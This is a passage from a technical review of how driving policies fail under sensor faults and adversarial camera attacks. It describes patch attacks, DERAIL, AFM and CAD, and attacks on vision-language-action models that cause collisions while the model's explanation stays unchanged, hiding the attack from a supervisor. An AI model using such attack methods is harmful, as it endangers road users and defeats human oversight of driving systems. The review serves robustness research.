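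Natural conditions were harder still. The network completed all three runs in normal conditions, one of three on a wet road, and none with mud on the windscreen, with raindrops, or in low sun. In low sun, two of the three runs ended in a collision within the first 14% of the route. Simulated raindrops at the highest strength had not stopped the same network, but that test used a shorter route on a different day. The study used one car on one street, where the network was also trained, so its failure rates don't carry over to other vehicles. The results are still a good reason to distrust a policy that has only passed tests with simulated rain.

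The team also corrupted the lidar data of a modular system on the same car. With one kind of noise, the system kept 96% of its usual detections on average, but the car failed at every strength tested. Randomly removing points cut detections to 74%, but the car finished even at the highest strength. During the runs, the system sometimes lost parked cars for a moment and then detected them again, which probably kept the planner from settling on a path. Brief errors can be dangerous if they keep recurring, even when the average detection rate is high.

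### Average and worst-case tests

Averages hide the worst cases even among ordinary faults. Suppose that dirt like Guo and Song's lands over the hazard in one scene out of four. AutoVLA's collision rate would then rise by

$$0.25 \times 4.8 + 0.75 \times 0.7 \approx 1.7 \text{ points},$$

which is about the margin of error in their experiment. A test with randomly placed dirt might well report no significant effect, although the driver of a car with dirt in the wrong place faces nearly three times that increase.

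Passing a noise test is almost no evidence of safety against an attack, because random errors largely cancel out, whereas an attacker can choose errors that add up. Random tests can estimate how often a policy will fail in service if their mix of faults resembles what the vehicle will meet. Placing one fault deliberately is better for finding out why the policy fails and what to repair. Adversarial tests measure how bad the output can get within a given limit on the attack, which is what a security assessment needs, but they don't estimate how often that will happen by chance.

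### Indoor robots with failing sensors

RobustNav, a 2021 benchmark by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, tested simulated indoor robots under seven visual corruptions, such as blur, low light and a cracked lens, and four motion corruptions, including drift and an inability to turn properly in one direction. Some standard agents performed much worse, and others failed completely.

Slow drift in the estimated position can do less harm. *ERA* (2026) tested an indoor object-search system with clean camera images but a position estimate that drifted after every action and was never corrected. By the end of an episode the estimate was off by 0.96 m and 11.4° on average, but the system kept 95% of its original success rate of 70.1%.

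*Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues, 2024) tested a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in a 10 by 10 metre maze while its sensor failed in part of the maze. Inside a square zone, either the camera image went black or each of the 20 laser distance readings had noise of up to five metres. The study compared several learning algorithms, including PPO, which learns directly which action to take, and DreamerV3, which also learns a model of how its surroundings change.

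DreamerV3 reached the goal in 90.8% of episodes and PPO in 71.6% when they used a camera with no blackout. A blackout zone of 3 by 3 metres reduced DreamerV3's success rate to 73.2%, and larger zones severely reduced every algorithm's. DreamerV3's memory of earlier images may have helped, but a version of PPO with memory gained no clear advantage, so memory alone doesn't explain the difference.

The researchers then trained the policies with 3 by 3 metre fault zones present. They call this adversarial training, but it was closer to practice with ordinary faults, because they placed the zones at random instead of searching for the most harmful places. After this training, DreamerV3 improved to 80.6% with the blackout zone but fell to 86.4% without it. With laser noise, the training helped PPO in large zones but made TD3, another algorithm, worse in every test.

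The PPO policy trained with laser noise succeeded more often because it took more risks. In 100 episodes with a 7 by 7 metre noise zone, the policy trained on clean data reached the goal 26 times, crashed 24 times and ran out of time 50 times, often because it stayed still inside the zone. The policy trained with noise reached the goal 49 times and crashed 51 times.

The reward explains much of this. Reaching the goal earned 1, a crash cost 1, and every other step cost 1/50, with at most 50 steps per episode. With $m$ steps left, waiting until the end costs $m/50$. Driving on blindly with a probability $p$ of reaching the goal earns about $2p - 1$, if we ignore the few steps it takes, so it pays whenever

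$$p > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{m}{50}\right).$$

With 40 steps left, a 10% chance of success is enough to justify the risk. If the penalty for a crash were 3 instead of 1, the robot would need a 55% chance. The policy trained on clean data had never encountered such noise, so it had not learned that the risk was worth taking.

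## How camera perturbations change the planned path

The same small change to a camera image affects different policies in different ways. If the policy outputs a steering angle, the angle drifts further as the perturbation grows. A planner that picks the best of many candidate paths may keep its path while the perturbation is small, then jump to a completely different one as it grows. A vision-language-action model that also explains its driving in text may change its path without changing the explanation.

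### Steering angles

For a small perturbation $\delta$, the output of a steering network $\pi$ changes by about

$$\pi(x+\delta) - \pi(x) \approx \nabla_x \pi(x) \cdot \delta,$$

so half the perturbation causes about half the change. *Adversarial Driving* (2021), an early study of such attacks, pushed a network's steering command, which ran from −1 to 1, to the left or the right. Over 800 attacks at a strength of 1 on the study's scale, a perturbation computed separately for each image moved the command by 0.478 on average, nearly half the way from straight ahead to the limit. A single perturbation for all images moved it by 0.111, and random noise of the same strength by only 0.002.

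The image-specific attack was thus about 240 times as strong as noise. The linear argument gave a ratio of about 199 for NVIDIA's 2016 network, so a real steering network can be roughly as sensitive as that simple model suggests. The single perturbation behaved differently as its strength increased:

| Attack strength | Shift from random noise | Shift from one perturbation for all images |
|---|---|---|
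| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.0373 |
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.1109 |
| 2 | 0.0048 | 0.1294 |
| 4 | 0.0150 | 0.1131 |
| 8 | 0.0278 | 0.1275 |

Raising the attack's strength above 2 did not increase its effect. According to the study, this is because a stronger pattern pushes the steering further in the intended direction on some images but in the opposite direction on others. Noise kept getting more harmful as its strength increased, so the attack's advantage over noise fell from a factor of nearly 190 to less than 5. The single perturbation still made the car hard to control in sharp bends.

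Attackers can also target speed. *UniAda* (2026) describes a single perturbation that disturbs steering and acceleration together. On three driving networks, it caused steering errors 2.9 to 8.6 degrees larger than the closest competing attack did.

Steering angle varies continuously, so researchers have to choose how large a change counts as a successful attack. In an example from *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (2020), a network's output for one road image was −0.042, and five attacks changed it to 0.031, 0.267, 0.365, 0.466 and 0.674. All five succeed if the threshold is a change of 0.05, three if it is 0.4, and one if it is 0.6.

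### A flip between two candidate paths

A planner with a fixed list of paths can't shift its output slightly, because it can only return a path from the list. Suppose it approaches a stopped van with two candidates. Path A brakes and ends 12 metres ahead, and path B continues for 40 metres, straight through the van. With invented scores, a growing perturbation might have this effect:

| Image | Score of A (brake) | Score of B (continue) | Planner's choice |
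|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.10 | 1.95 | A, 12 m |
| Weak perturbation | 2.05 | 2.01 | A, 12 m |
| Slightly stronger | 2.02 | 2.04 | B, 40 m |

The weak perturbation removes most of the margin between the scores but does not change the path. A slightly stronger one moves the endpoint by 28 metres. In a test that measured only changes in the path, the planner would appear perfectly robust to the weak perturbation, even though a slightly stronger one makes it drive into the van.

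The jump also creates a difficulty for the attacker. Almost everywhere, a tiny change to the image has no effect on the chosen path, so its gradient is zero and PGD has no slope to follow. Bouzidi and colleagues get around this by computing gradients for a weighted average of all the candidates,

$$\hat{\tau} = \sum_v \frac{e^{\beta \ell_v}}{\sum_j e^{\beta \ell_j}}\, \tau^{(v)},$$

where $\ell_v$ is the score of path $\tau^{(v)}$ and $\beta$ controls how strongly the best score dominates. With $\beta = 1$, the average endpoint in the example moves smoothly from 25.0 metres to 25.7 and then 26.1. This average exists only in the attacker's calculation, and the planner itself still picks the path with the top score.

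### DERAIL

Bouzidi and colleagues tested their attack, DERAIL, on DiffusionDrive, which refines 20 anchor paths, and on three versions of GTRS, which scores thousands of fixed paths. A perturbed image changes the feature map, which changes the scores of the candidate paths but not the paths themselves. No later check can reject a dangerous choice.

Whether the choice flips depends on the margin $m$ between the best path and a dangerous one. If a change of size $d$ in the feature map can move any score by at most $Ld$, the margin can shrink by at most $2Ld$, so a flip needs

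$$d \ge \frac{m}{2L}.$$

A change larger than this is necessary for a flip but not sufficient, because it might raise or lower both scores together without changing their order. The paper incorrectly presents it as sufficient.

Bouzidi and colleagues also argue that a long list of candidate paths is likely to include a dangerous one that scores close to the best. This is plausible, but they report no measurements of the gaps between scores, and the version of GTRS with the most candidates was the hardest to attack.

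The attack maximises a weighted sum of three terms. With $x_t$ and $y_t$ as the car's forward and sideways positions at step $t$, and $\Delta_t$ as the distance between successive waypoints, they are

$$L_{\text{forward}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t x_t - \gamma \sum_t |y_t|,$$

$$L_{\text{sideways}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t |y_t| + \mu \max_t |y_t|,$$

$$L_{\text{braking}} = -\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_t \Delta_t + \lambda \sum_t (\Delta_t - \Delta_{t-1})^2.$$

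The forward term rewards driving straight ahead as far as possible, the sideways term rewards leaving the lane, and the braking term rewards short, uneven steps. None of these terms uses the position of another vehicle or the edge of the road, so the attacker needs no labelled data. Driving straight ahead causes collisions because something is often in front of the car.

In a separate test, removing the forward term reduced DiffusionDrive's collision rate under attack from 63% to 41%, and removing the sideways term reduced its off-road rate from 41% to 4%. Three of the four planners collided more often without the braking term, which partly counteracts the forward term.

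The main test allowed a change of 8/255 to the front camera's image:

| Planner | Collisions, clean | Collisions, DP-Attacker | Collisions, DERAIL | Off-road, clean | Off-road, DERAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 21.0% | 38.4% | 2.0% | 32.0% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 17.9% | 50.7% | 3.5% | 60.4% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 30.8% | 45.0% | 0.4% | 47.9% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 7.5% | 25.8% | 1.0% | 10.5% |

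The paper's conclusion gives 60.4% as the highest collision rate, but that figure is the off-road rate of GTRS-DP.

DP-Attacker is an earlier method from robot manipulation that tries to maximise the planner's training loss. It had the same budget and number of search steps as DERAIL, so its weaker results come mostly from its objective. In two recordings, DERAIL's gradient had an average cosine similarity of 0.35 and 0.50 with a gradient computed specifically to cause collisions, whereas the similarity for DP-Attacker's gradient was close to zero. Another method pushed the encoder's output as far as possible from its clean value, yet DiffusionDrive's collision rate stayed at 1.0%. A large change to the feature map can be harmless if the same path still has the top score.

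The attack also works with smaller changes. GTRS-Aug collided in 30% of scenes with a perturbation budget of 2/255, 51% with 8/255, and 54% with 16/255 or 32/255, so most of the collision risk was already present with changes that are hard to see.

In a further test, the choice of camera mattered more for some planners than for others. Attacks on the front camera led to collisions in 37% to 54% of scenes. Attacks on a side camera led the three GTRS planners to collide in 17% to 25% of scenes, compared with 11% to 15% on clean images. DiffusionDrive collided in 41% of scenes under attacks on either side camera, close to the 44% for the front camera, so protecting only its front camera would achieve little.

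A single perturbation prepared in advance caused collisions in 35% of DiffusionDrive's scenes. On GTRS-DP, it lowered the driving score slightly more than perturbations computed for each frame did. The frame-by-frame search could have found the same perturbation, so it evidently missed stronger attacks, and the published rates may not be worst cases.

### Collisions in NAVSIM

The DERAIL results come from NAVSIM, which scores a single four-second path without simulating how following it would change later camera frames. A collision rate of 38% means that 38% of these paths would hit something if the car followed them to the end. On the road, the car would replan from a new image within a fraction of a second. The new plan could correct the mistake, or the car could already be in a position where it drives worse.

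Other vehicles in NAVSIM repeat their recorded movements, so they can't brake when the planner's car stops suddenly in front of them. To avoid blaming the planner for the resulting collisions, *NAVSIM* ignores some collisions, including those that happen while the planner's car is standing still. An attack that makes a car stop in fast traffic could therefore be very dangerous without raising the collision rate.

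Wang, Jiang and colleagues found that NAVSIM's collision measure had a rank correlation of 0.45 with closed-loop driving scores across eight planners, compared with 0.83 for its measure of progress. However, these planners all drove on clean images, and their collision scores differed little because they all avoided at-fault collisions in 97.8% to 99.5% of scenes. Differences as large as those DERAIL caused are probably a better guide to closed-loop driving, though nobody has checked this for attacked planners.

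### Patches and attack success rates

Bouzidi and colleagues also simulated printed patches by pasting a pattern onto the nearest suitable vehicle, usually 5 to 10 metres ahead. The patch covered half the vehicle's height and width in the image. They optimised one patch for each recording, with random rotations, shifts and changes of size, and compared it with a patch of random colours. Averaged over all the recordings they used, the collision rates were:

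| Planner | No patch | Random patch | DERAIL patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The patch is much weaker than the pixel attack because it has to work in many scenes and covers only part of the image. In this simulation, it is a real threat to DiffusionDrive but hardly affects GTRS-DP. Nobody printed or photographed the patch, so the test leaves out the effects of ink, lighting and the camera lens.

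The paper's "attack success rate" looks far more alarming because it counts an attack as successful if the driving score falls at all. In a test on one recording, the random patch had a 100% success rate against GTRS-Aug, although the score fell by only 0.01% and the collision rate stayed at 16.7%. The success rate apparently counts whole recordings, since every value in this test is either 0 or 100%. The collision rates in this test are all multiples of one twelfth, which suggests that the recording contained only twelve usable scenes. DiffusionDrive's increase from 16.7% to 33.3% would then be two extra collisions.

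An attack counted as successful if it lowered a recording's average score, however small the drop. Across all recordings, random patches succeeded 42% to 55% of the time, about as often as a meaningless change would by chance. DERAIL's patches succeeded 51% to 69% of the time, and its pixel attack succeeded 100% of the time on all four planners. Because even tiny drops count as successes, the rise in collisions over both clean images and random changes is much better evidence of danger.

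### Vision-language-action models

When a model outputs its path as tokens, a camera perturbation can switch one token to another, much as it can change which path a planner picks from a list. Other models compute the path as continuous numbers from the same internal state that produces their text. An attacker can try to disturb the image encoder in either kind of model so that the error spreads to the planned path.

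Adversarial Flow Matching (AFM), by Zeng and colleagues, compresses the image into a short numerical code and alters that code instead of adding a pattern to the pixels. A generative network then turns the altered code back into a natural-looking image. Over 50 rounds, AFM adjusts the alteration to move the Transformer's features as far as possible from their clean values, with extra weight on the road and on regions that receive the most attention. It doesn't target a particular driving mistake.

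They tested it on SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, and on TransFuser, which combines camera images with lidar. They counted an attack as successful if the predicted path led to a collision, left the road or strayed too far from the lane. They used structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, to measure how much the attack changed the image.

On SimLingo, AFM succeeded in 87% of daytime scenes and 86% of night scenes. In daylight it moved the path by 3.4 metres on average, with a similarity of 0.96. PGD succeeded in 95% of daytime scenes, but with a similarity of only 0.80. AFM therefore succeeded less often than PGD but changed the image less visibly. On TransFuser, AFM succeeded in 88% of ordinary highway scenes and 69% of scenes with dense traffic at junctions, with a similarity of 0.88. Zeng and colleagues call AFM's changes imperceptible based on computed measures,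 which can't fully replace a test with human viewers.

These results seem to conflict with the DERAIL comparison, in which disturbing the encoder barely affected DiffusionDrive. One possible reason is that TransFuser predicts waypoints directly, so its path shifts whenever the features do, whereas DiffusionDrive chooses a different path only if the change in features reorders the scores of its candidate paths. AFM also limits the image change differently and defines success more broadly, which may explain part of the difference.

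Zeng and colleagues also let SimLingo drive ten Bench2Drive routes while they attacked one frame in ten:

| Attack | Average route completed | Off-road rate | Collisions per route | Routes with the car blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| FGSM | 42% | 15% | 2.7 | 70% |
| PGD | 23% | 16% | 2.4 | 70% |
| NCF (colour changes) | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| AFM | 17% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% |

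Under NCF the car never set off, so NCF looks like the strongest attack if route completion is the only measure. AFM made the car leave the road much more often than the other attacks. FGSM caused more collisions per route, partly because the car got further before it failed.

AFM takes about 6.7 seconds to compute the perturbation for one frame on a powerful graphics card, and a car at 50 km/h travels 93 metres in that time. At 30 frames per second, attacking one frame in ten would require a new perturbation every third of a second, which is possible only in a simulator that can be paused, not on the road. Zeng and colleagues suggest attacking only at critical moments or preparing printed patterns in advance, but they tested neither in closed loop.

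### Unchanged explanations

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Say the Same, Act Differently* that reading a model's explanation can completely fail to reveal an attack. They studied NVIDIA's Alpamayo, which generates both its explanation and its planned path from the same hidden state, a long list of numbers inside the network. Many different states produce exactly the same words, so the state can change in ways that affect only the path.

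For each scene, one study computed the direction in which a small change to the model's hidden state moves the planned path the most. Only 1.87% of this direction, by length, overlapped with the directions that affect the model's text explanation. The study removed this overlap and used 200 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) to find image changes that pushed the hidden state along the remaining direction. In 52.6% of 154 scenes, the new path hit a vehicle or other road user that the original path had avoided, while the explanation stayed the same word for word. Changing only a patch of the front camera's image had the same result in 35.1% of scenes.

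These figures are more useful than a rate of lowered scores because they count only new collisions. However, like the DERAIL results, they come from comparing single plans with recorded traffic, and the attacker had full access to the model.

The explanations were imprecise even without an attack. In 84.3% of 1,181 clean scenes, a second language model correctly predicted from the explanations whether the car would stop. But the same sentence about keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead accompanied 245 plans, which ranged from 10 to 208 metres in length. A supervisor who read only that sentence couldn't have known whether the car was about to crawl or drive at motorway speed.

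### Attacks without access to the model

*Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents CAD, an attack that needs neither the target model's weights nor any queries to it. CAD relies on CLIP, a public model that converts images and sentences into comparable lists of numbers. First, a language model takes a wrong driving decision and writes a false description of the scene that would justify it, such as a red light being green. CAD then changes the pixels so that CLIP's numbers for the image move closer to those for the false description. It also tries to reverse CLIP's classification of the scene as safe or unsafe and to move the image away from its clean version.

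CAD's perturbation limit was 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 25 brightness levels, roughly three times DERAIL's limit. In the CARLA simulator, attacking one frame in 50 with CAD lowered the driving score of an agent called LMDrive from 49.3 to 40.0 over three runs. PGD perturbations made for another model lowered it only to 47.5. Most of CAD's other tests scored answers to questions about driving scenes, so they don't show how a path would change.

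The same team printed patches to attack two small robots. The robots reached the end of their routes without a collision in 13 of 18 runs without patches and in 2 of 18 runs with them. However, the robots used one language model to choose a manoeuvre and another to turn it into wheel speeds, which is an unusual design for a car. The team also attached the patches to a stop sign and an obstacle vehicle without comparing them with a random patch, so covering part of these objects may explain some of the failures.

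*Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) proposes attacking video by perturbing only selected frames, with a pattern designed to work for differently worded instructions.

### Transfer between planners

DERAIL perturbations made for one planner worked poorly on others. One made for GTRS-DP raised GTRS-Dense's collision rate from 6.3% to 10.1%, and one made for GTRS-Dense raised GTRS-DP's collision rate from 5.1% to 11.4%. Bouzidi and colleagues found almost no transfer between GTRS and DiffusionDrive. The GTRS planners share an image encoder and prepare images the same way. DiffusionDrive has a different encoder and a lower image resolution, so the same pixel pattern reaches its first layer in a different form.

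Zeng and colleagues are more optimistic about AFM as a near-black-box attack, but their results depend heavily on which model the images were made for. AFM images made for SimLingo succeeded against TransFuser in only 12.8% of cases. Those made for TransFuser succeeded against SimLingo in 46.7%, but all six methods they compared scored between 45% and 51% on this test. NCF even did better against SimLingo with images made for TransFuser (45%) than with images made for SimLingo itself (25% to 32%). SimLingo may cope badly with any disturbance to images from TransFuser's dataset, and a comparison with random noise would have helped to settle this.

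*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) describes images made to add false road boundaries to a map-building network's output. These images also moved the path of VAD, a separate planner, by about 0.45 metres. Two other kinds of attack moved it by almost exactly the same amount, so there is little reason to attribute the shift to this particular method.

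Patches transfer much better between closely related models. *Beyond Crash* (2026) tested patches made for one version of the driving model TCP on another version, which had the same type of image network but different later layers. The patches worked about as well as they did when the attacker knew the target's weights. They also worked after the target model was trained further. A software update may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who has a copy of the previous version.

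## From a wrong output to a crash

A planned path that runs through a parked van causes a crash only if the car follows it for long enough. The car takes time to turn or speed up, new camera images arrive many times a second, and a controller or a hand-written rule may change the command before it reaches the wheels. Open-loop tests leave out most of these effects.

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) examined this gap for attacks that hide objects such as stop signs and pedestrians from object detectors. It tested three attacks on four detectors, together with the tracking, planning and control that turn detections into driving. It found limitations that kept the attacks from strongly affecting the whole system, and proposed an attack designed with the whole system in mind. The rest of a car's software can thus weaken an attack on one part, but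 an attacker who plans for this may still succeed.

### A steering error of one degree

The kinematic bicycle model is a simple description of a moving car, with one wheel at the front, one at the back and no tyre slip. *TransFuser* (2022) describes using a model of this kind to forecast the paths of nearby cars when generating training data. At speed $v$, with a distance $L$ between the axles and the front wheel turned by an angle $\delta$, the car's heading $\theta$ changes at the rate

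$$\dot\theta = \frac{v}{L}\tan\delta.$$

As long as the change in heading is small, the sideways drift after $t$ seconds is

$$y \approx \frac{v^2 \tan\delta}{2L}\,t^2.$$

A constant steering error of 1° changes a car's heading by 3.7° per second if the car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and has 2.7 metres between its axles. If nothing corrects the error, the car drifts sideways by 0.08 m in half a second, 0.32 m in one second and 1.29 m in two. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 m to spare on each side, so it crosses the line after about 1.6 seconds.

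The drift depends on $vt$, the distance travelled, so the car crosses the line after about 16 metres at any speed. At 20 m/s that takes 0.8 seconds.

A single bad frame has a much smaller effect. At 20 frames per second, a 1° error in one frame turns the car by about 0.2°. The car then drifts sideways by about 3 cm per second until its heading is corrected.

Late braking is harder to correct. A car at 10 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 8.3 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is standing 10 metres ahead and the policy misses them for half a second, the car travels 5 metres before it starts to brake and hits the pedestrian at about 23 km/h, even if the policy brakes correctly from then on.

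### Feedback and unfamiliar views

In normal driving, a policy corrects drift because each new image shows where the car is in its lane. Suppose the policy steers back by 2° for every metre the car is off centre, with an extra term that straightens the heading. If an attack adds a constant 1° to the left, the car drifts left until the correction cancels the error, then settles half a metre off centre, still inside its lane. Without feedback, the same error would take the car over the line in 1.6 seconds.

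Feedback can correct the car's course only if the policy still measures the car's position correctly. If a patch makes the lane appear 1.5 metres further left than it is, feedback steers the car to the false lane centre and holds it there. Correcting that error requires a measurement that the patch doesn't affect, such as GPS.

Large drifts cause another problem in policies that imitate recorded driving. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Trajectory-guided Control Prediction for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, the paper that introduced TCP, that this training treats each moment as independent, although each action changes what the car encounters next. Images from a car a metre off centre are rare in the training data, so the policy's next output is less reliable and can push the car further away.

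Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability $p$ at each step. If it recovers immediately, it makes about $pT$ mistakes on average in $T$ steps. If one mistake leads to unfamiliar views in which every later output is also wrong, the average is about $pT^2/2$, as long as $pT$ is small. With $p = 0.001$ and ten seconds at 20 steps per second ($T = 200$), this raises the expected number of wrong outputs from 0.2 to about 20.

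Successful CARLA agents recover much better than this. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) traced much of this ability to the GPS targets along the route, which lie in the middle of the lane. When they forced a car out of its lane, the predicted waypoints bent towards the nearest target, and following them brought the car back to familiar views. They also trained a version of TransFuser that received commands such as "turn right" instead of GPS targets. It completed 56% of the route on average and strayed far from it 0.86 times per kilometre, compared with 84% and zero for the version with targets.

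However, the targets are about 30 metres apart on average, and a car at 10 m/s needs three seconds to cover that distance. In that time, an uncorrected 1° error grows to 2.9 metres. A car that heads straight for a distant target may also cut the corner if the target lies beyond a bend. Jaeger and colleagues show both TCP and TransFuser driving into the opposing lane at night for this reason, without any attack.

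### Patches against three CARLA agents

Wong and colleagues tested patches on TCP, NEAT and Rails in one CARLA town and left the agents' code unchanged for the main tests. They chose a straight road and a right turn, which all three agents drove without infractions when no patch was present.

On the straight road, patches designed to stop the car worked against all three agents, and none completed the route. For TCP, the team also tried a patch of random noise and one optimised without allowing for changes in colour and lighting. The car drove past both. Three repeats of the test gave the same result.

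These agents have little protection against a false stop. In TCP and NEAT, the distance between waypoints sets the speed, so a patch that pulls the waypoints together makes the controller stop the car. The GPS rules check the direction of travel but don't check whether the road ahead is clear. *NEAT* (2021) describes an additional red-light signal that goes to the speed controller, but it is meant to stop the car, not restart it. A false stop is mostly a nuisance on an empty street, but in fast traffic it could cause a rear-end collision, which this experiment didn't test.

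The team then tried to steer TCP and NEAT off course. On the straight road, the patches were meant to send the car into the opposing lane, and at the turn they were meant to make it drive straight on. The patches misled the networks, but none achieved its goal. On the straight road, for example, TCP's waypoints pointed left, but the steering command didn't follow them.

To find out which part had protected the car, the team switched off the GPS rules that can override the waypoints. They also replaced the network's output with a constant false angle, which is a more persistent error than a patch is likely to cause:

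| Steering error | GPS rules | TCP | NEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | on | stays in lane | stays in lane |
| Patch | off | leaves lane | still makes the turn |
| Constant false angle | on | stays in lane | stays in lane |
| Constant false angle | off | leaves lane | leaves lane |

Wong and colleagues suggest that NEAT's PID controller counteracted the patch when the rules were off. But the same controller let the constant false angle through, so it isn't a reliable safeguard. The patch may have failed because it changed the angle too little or too briefly.

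The GPS rules were clearly decisive for TCP, but the experiment covers only two locations, and at both the rules were strong enough to block even a constant false angle. The team calculated that the rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the town. Steering attacks may be possible elsewhere, but nobody has tested patches there.

The experiment also assumes that GPS works and that the attacker can't interfere with it. In CARLA, daylight bleached the patches' colours, so the team turned off the lighting effects on them, which made the attack easier than it would be on a real street. But the patches targeted only the network. An attacker who knew the GPS rule's threshold could aim for an error too small to trigger it, and even a 1° error is enough to leave the lane if nothing else corrects it.

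### Continuous and intermittent camera attacks

A patch affects the car only while it is in the camera's view. In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that can last the whole drive or affect only some frames. They ran two driving agents, TransFuser and InterFuser, on a 1,130-metre route through dense traffic in CARLA and corrupted only the camera images. Lidar, GPS and the other sensors kept working. The attacker had no access to either agent's network.

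One attack blurred the images, another added ghost objects within a small perturbation budget, and a third added coloured strips like those from electromagnetic interference. Each attack affected every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh. With 20 frames per second, every eleventh frame means about two per second. The results for blur were:

| Agent | Blurred frames | Driving score | Route completed | Collisions | Mean distance from lane centre |
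|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | none | 100 | 100% | 0 | 0.23 m |
| TransFuser | every 11th | 36 | 100% | 2 | 0.22 m |
| TransFuser | every 4th | 18 | 100% | 3 | 0.13 m |
| TransFuser | all | 0.13 | 65% | 11 | 1.47 m |
| InterFuser | none | 74 | 74% | 0 | 0.14 m |
| InterFuser | every 11th | 70 | 100% | 0 | 0.19 m |
| InterFuser | every 4th | 26 | 75% | 1 | 0.10 m |
| InterFuser | all | 1.5 | 9% | 2 | 5.13 m |

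TransFuser's score of 36 is $100 \times 0.6 \times 0.6$, so both collisions were with vehicles. With every fourth frame blurred, the only combination of three collision penalties that gives its score of 18 is $100 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.5$, so the car hit two vehicles and a pedestrian.

Continuous blur made both cars leave their lanes, but intermittent blur did not. With intermittent blur, TransFuser stayed at least as close to the lane centre as it had on clean images. The bicycle model predicts this for brief steering errors, which the next clean frames can correct. The collisions in these runs probably came from wrong decisions about speed.

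TransFuser scored 0.26 with severe coloured strips in every frame, almost as low as with continuous blur. But with the strips, the car got stuck after about three metres without hitting anything, whereas with the blur it drove more than 700 metres, hit eleven things and ran three red lights.

Across all the attacks, InterFuser scored higher than TransFuser in 13 of 18 settings, lower in four, and the same in one. Sahu and colleagues attribute InterFuser's advantage to its safety controller.

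### InterFuser's safety controller

In *Safety-Enhanced Autonomous Driving Using Interpretable Sensor Fusion Transformer*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave InterFuser's network several outputs besides waypoints. One is a map of the area up to 20 metres ahead and 10 metres to either side, divided into one-metre cells. For each cell, the network estimates the probability that an object is present, along with the object's size, heading and speed. The network also predicts the state of the traffic light and whether a stop sign is ahead.

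A conventional program, the safety controller, uses these outputs to limit the car's speed. It counts an object as present if the probability in a cell is above 0.9, or if it is above 0.5 and higher than in the surrounding cells. It then tracks the objects and extends their recent motion into the future. From this it calculates how far the car can safely travel in the next half-second, $s_1$, and in the next full second, $s_2$, after subtracting a margin of two metres. With a current speed $v_0$ and $T = 0.5$ seconds, it picks the highest next speed $v_1$ for which some later speed $v_2$ satisfies

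$$(v_0+v_1)T \le s_1, \qquad (v_0+v_1)T + (v_1+v_2)T \le s_2,$$

within limits on speed and acceleration. If a car is moving at 5 m/s and has four metres of safe distance in the next half-second, the first condition allows it to aim for at most 3 m/s. The formula is cautious, because the left-hand sides are twice the distance the car would cover at a steady acceleration. The controller also orders an emergency stop if the light isn't green or there is a stop sign ahead.

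In tests without an attack, the controller raised InterFuser's driving score from 43.9 to 51.6 and reduced red-light violations from 0.10 to 0.02 per kilometre, but the car completed less of its routes, 89% instead of 96%.

The controller has two weaknesses under attack. It limits only the speed, while the steering still follows the first two waypoints. That fits the result with continuous blur, where InterFuser ended up five metres from the lane centre on average and did 45% of its driving outside its lanes. The controller also relies on the network's own map of objects. If a corrupted image lowers the probability of a pedestrian below 0.5, the controller won't brake for them. The network also uses lidar, which may still reveal the pedestrian, but the controller doesn't check the lidar data separately. Shao and colleagues attributed 45% of the failures they analysed to objects that the network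 had missed even without an attack.

The GPS rules in TCP and NEAT are more independent, because a camera attack doesn't change the position of the next target. TransFuser has a check that uses lidar directly, but it normally applies only when the car has stood still for 55 seconds. The car then creeps forward unless lidar detects something just in front of it.

Sahu and colleagues didn't test InterFuser with its safety controller switched off. The two agents also have different networks and process their camera images differently, so the controller is a plausible but unproven reason for InterFuser's better results.

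### How much one route can prove

A weakness of the *AD2* results is that they all come from a single route, apparently with one run per setting. Without an attack, InterFuser drove so cautiously that it ran out of time after 74% of the route. Under attack, it finished the route in 16 of 18 runs and scored a perfect 100 in three of them. Coloured strips in a camera image are unlikely to improve its driving, so chance must have had a large effect.

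Sahu and colleagues point out that a small change in one command can alter how the surrounding traffic behaves for the rest of the drive. The simulator also has some randomness. In *TransFuser*, one trained model scored 59.5, 44.2 and 44.9 in three runs over the same 36 routes. Across the three trained versions of the model, repeat runs typically differed from their average by about 5 points. If the routes vary independently, the spread on a single route is $\sqrt{36} = 6$ times as large, or about 30 points.

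A single red-light violation can lower a route's score by 30 points, so a drop of that size on one route is weak evidence of harm. TransFuser's perfect score without an attack was also unusual, since Jaeger and colleagues list average scores of 47 for both TransFuser and InterFuser over the 36 routes. Some of TransFuser's collisions under attack might have happened without the attack.

The evidence for continuous blur is much stronger. Both agents' scores fell almost to zero, and both cars left their lanes. Both scores also fell steadily as the share of blurred frames grew. The results for ghost objects and coloured strips have no such pattern. TransFuser scored 100 when medium or severe strips appeared in every fourth frame but 21.6 when they appeared in every eleventh.

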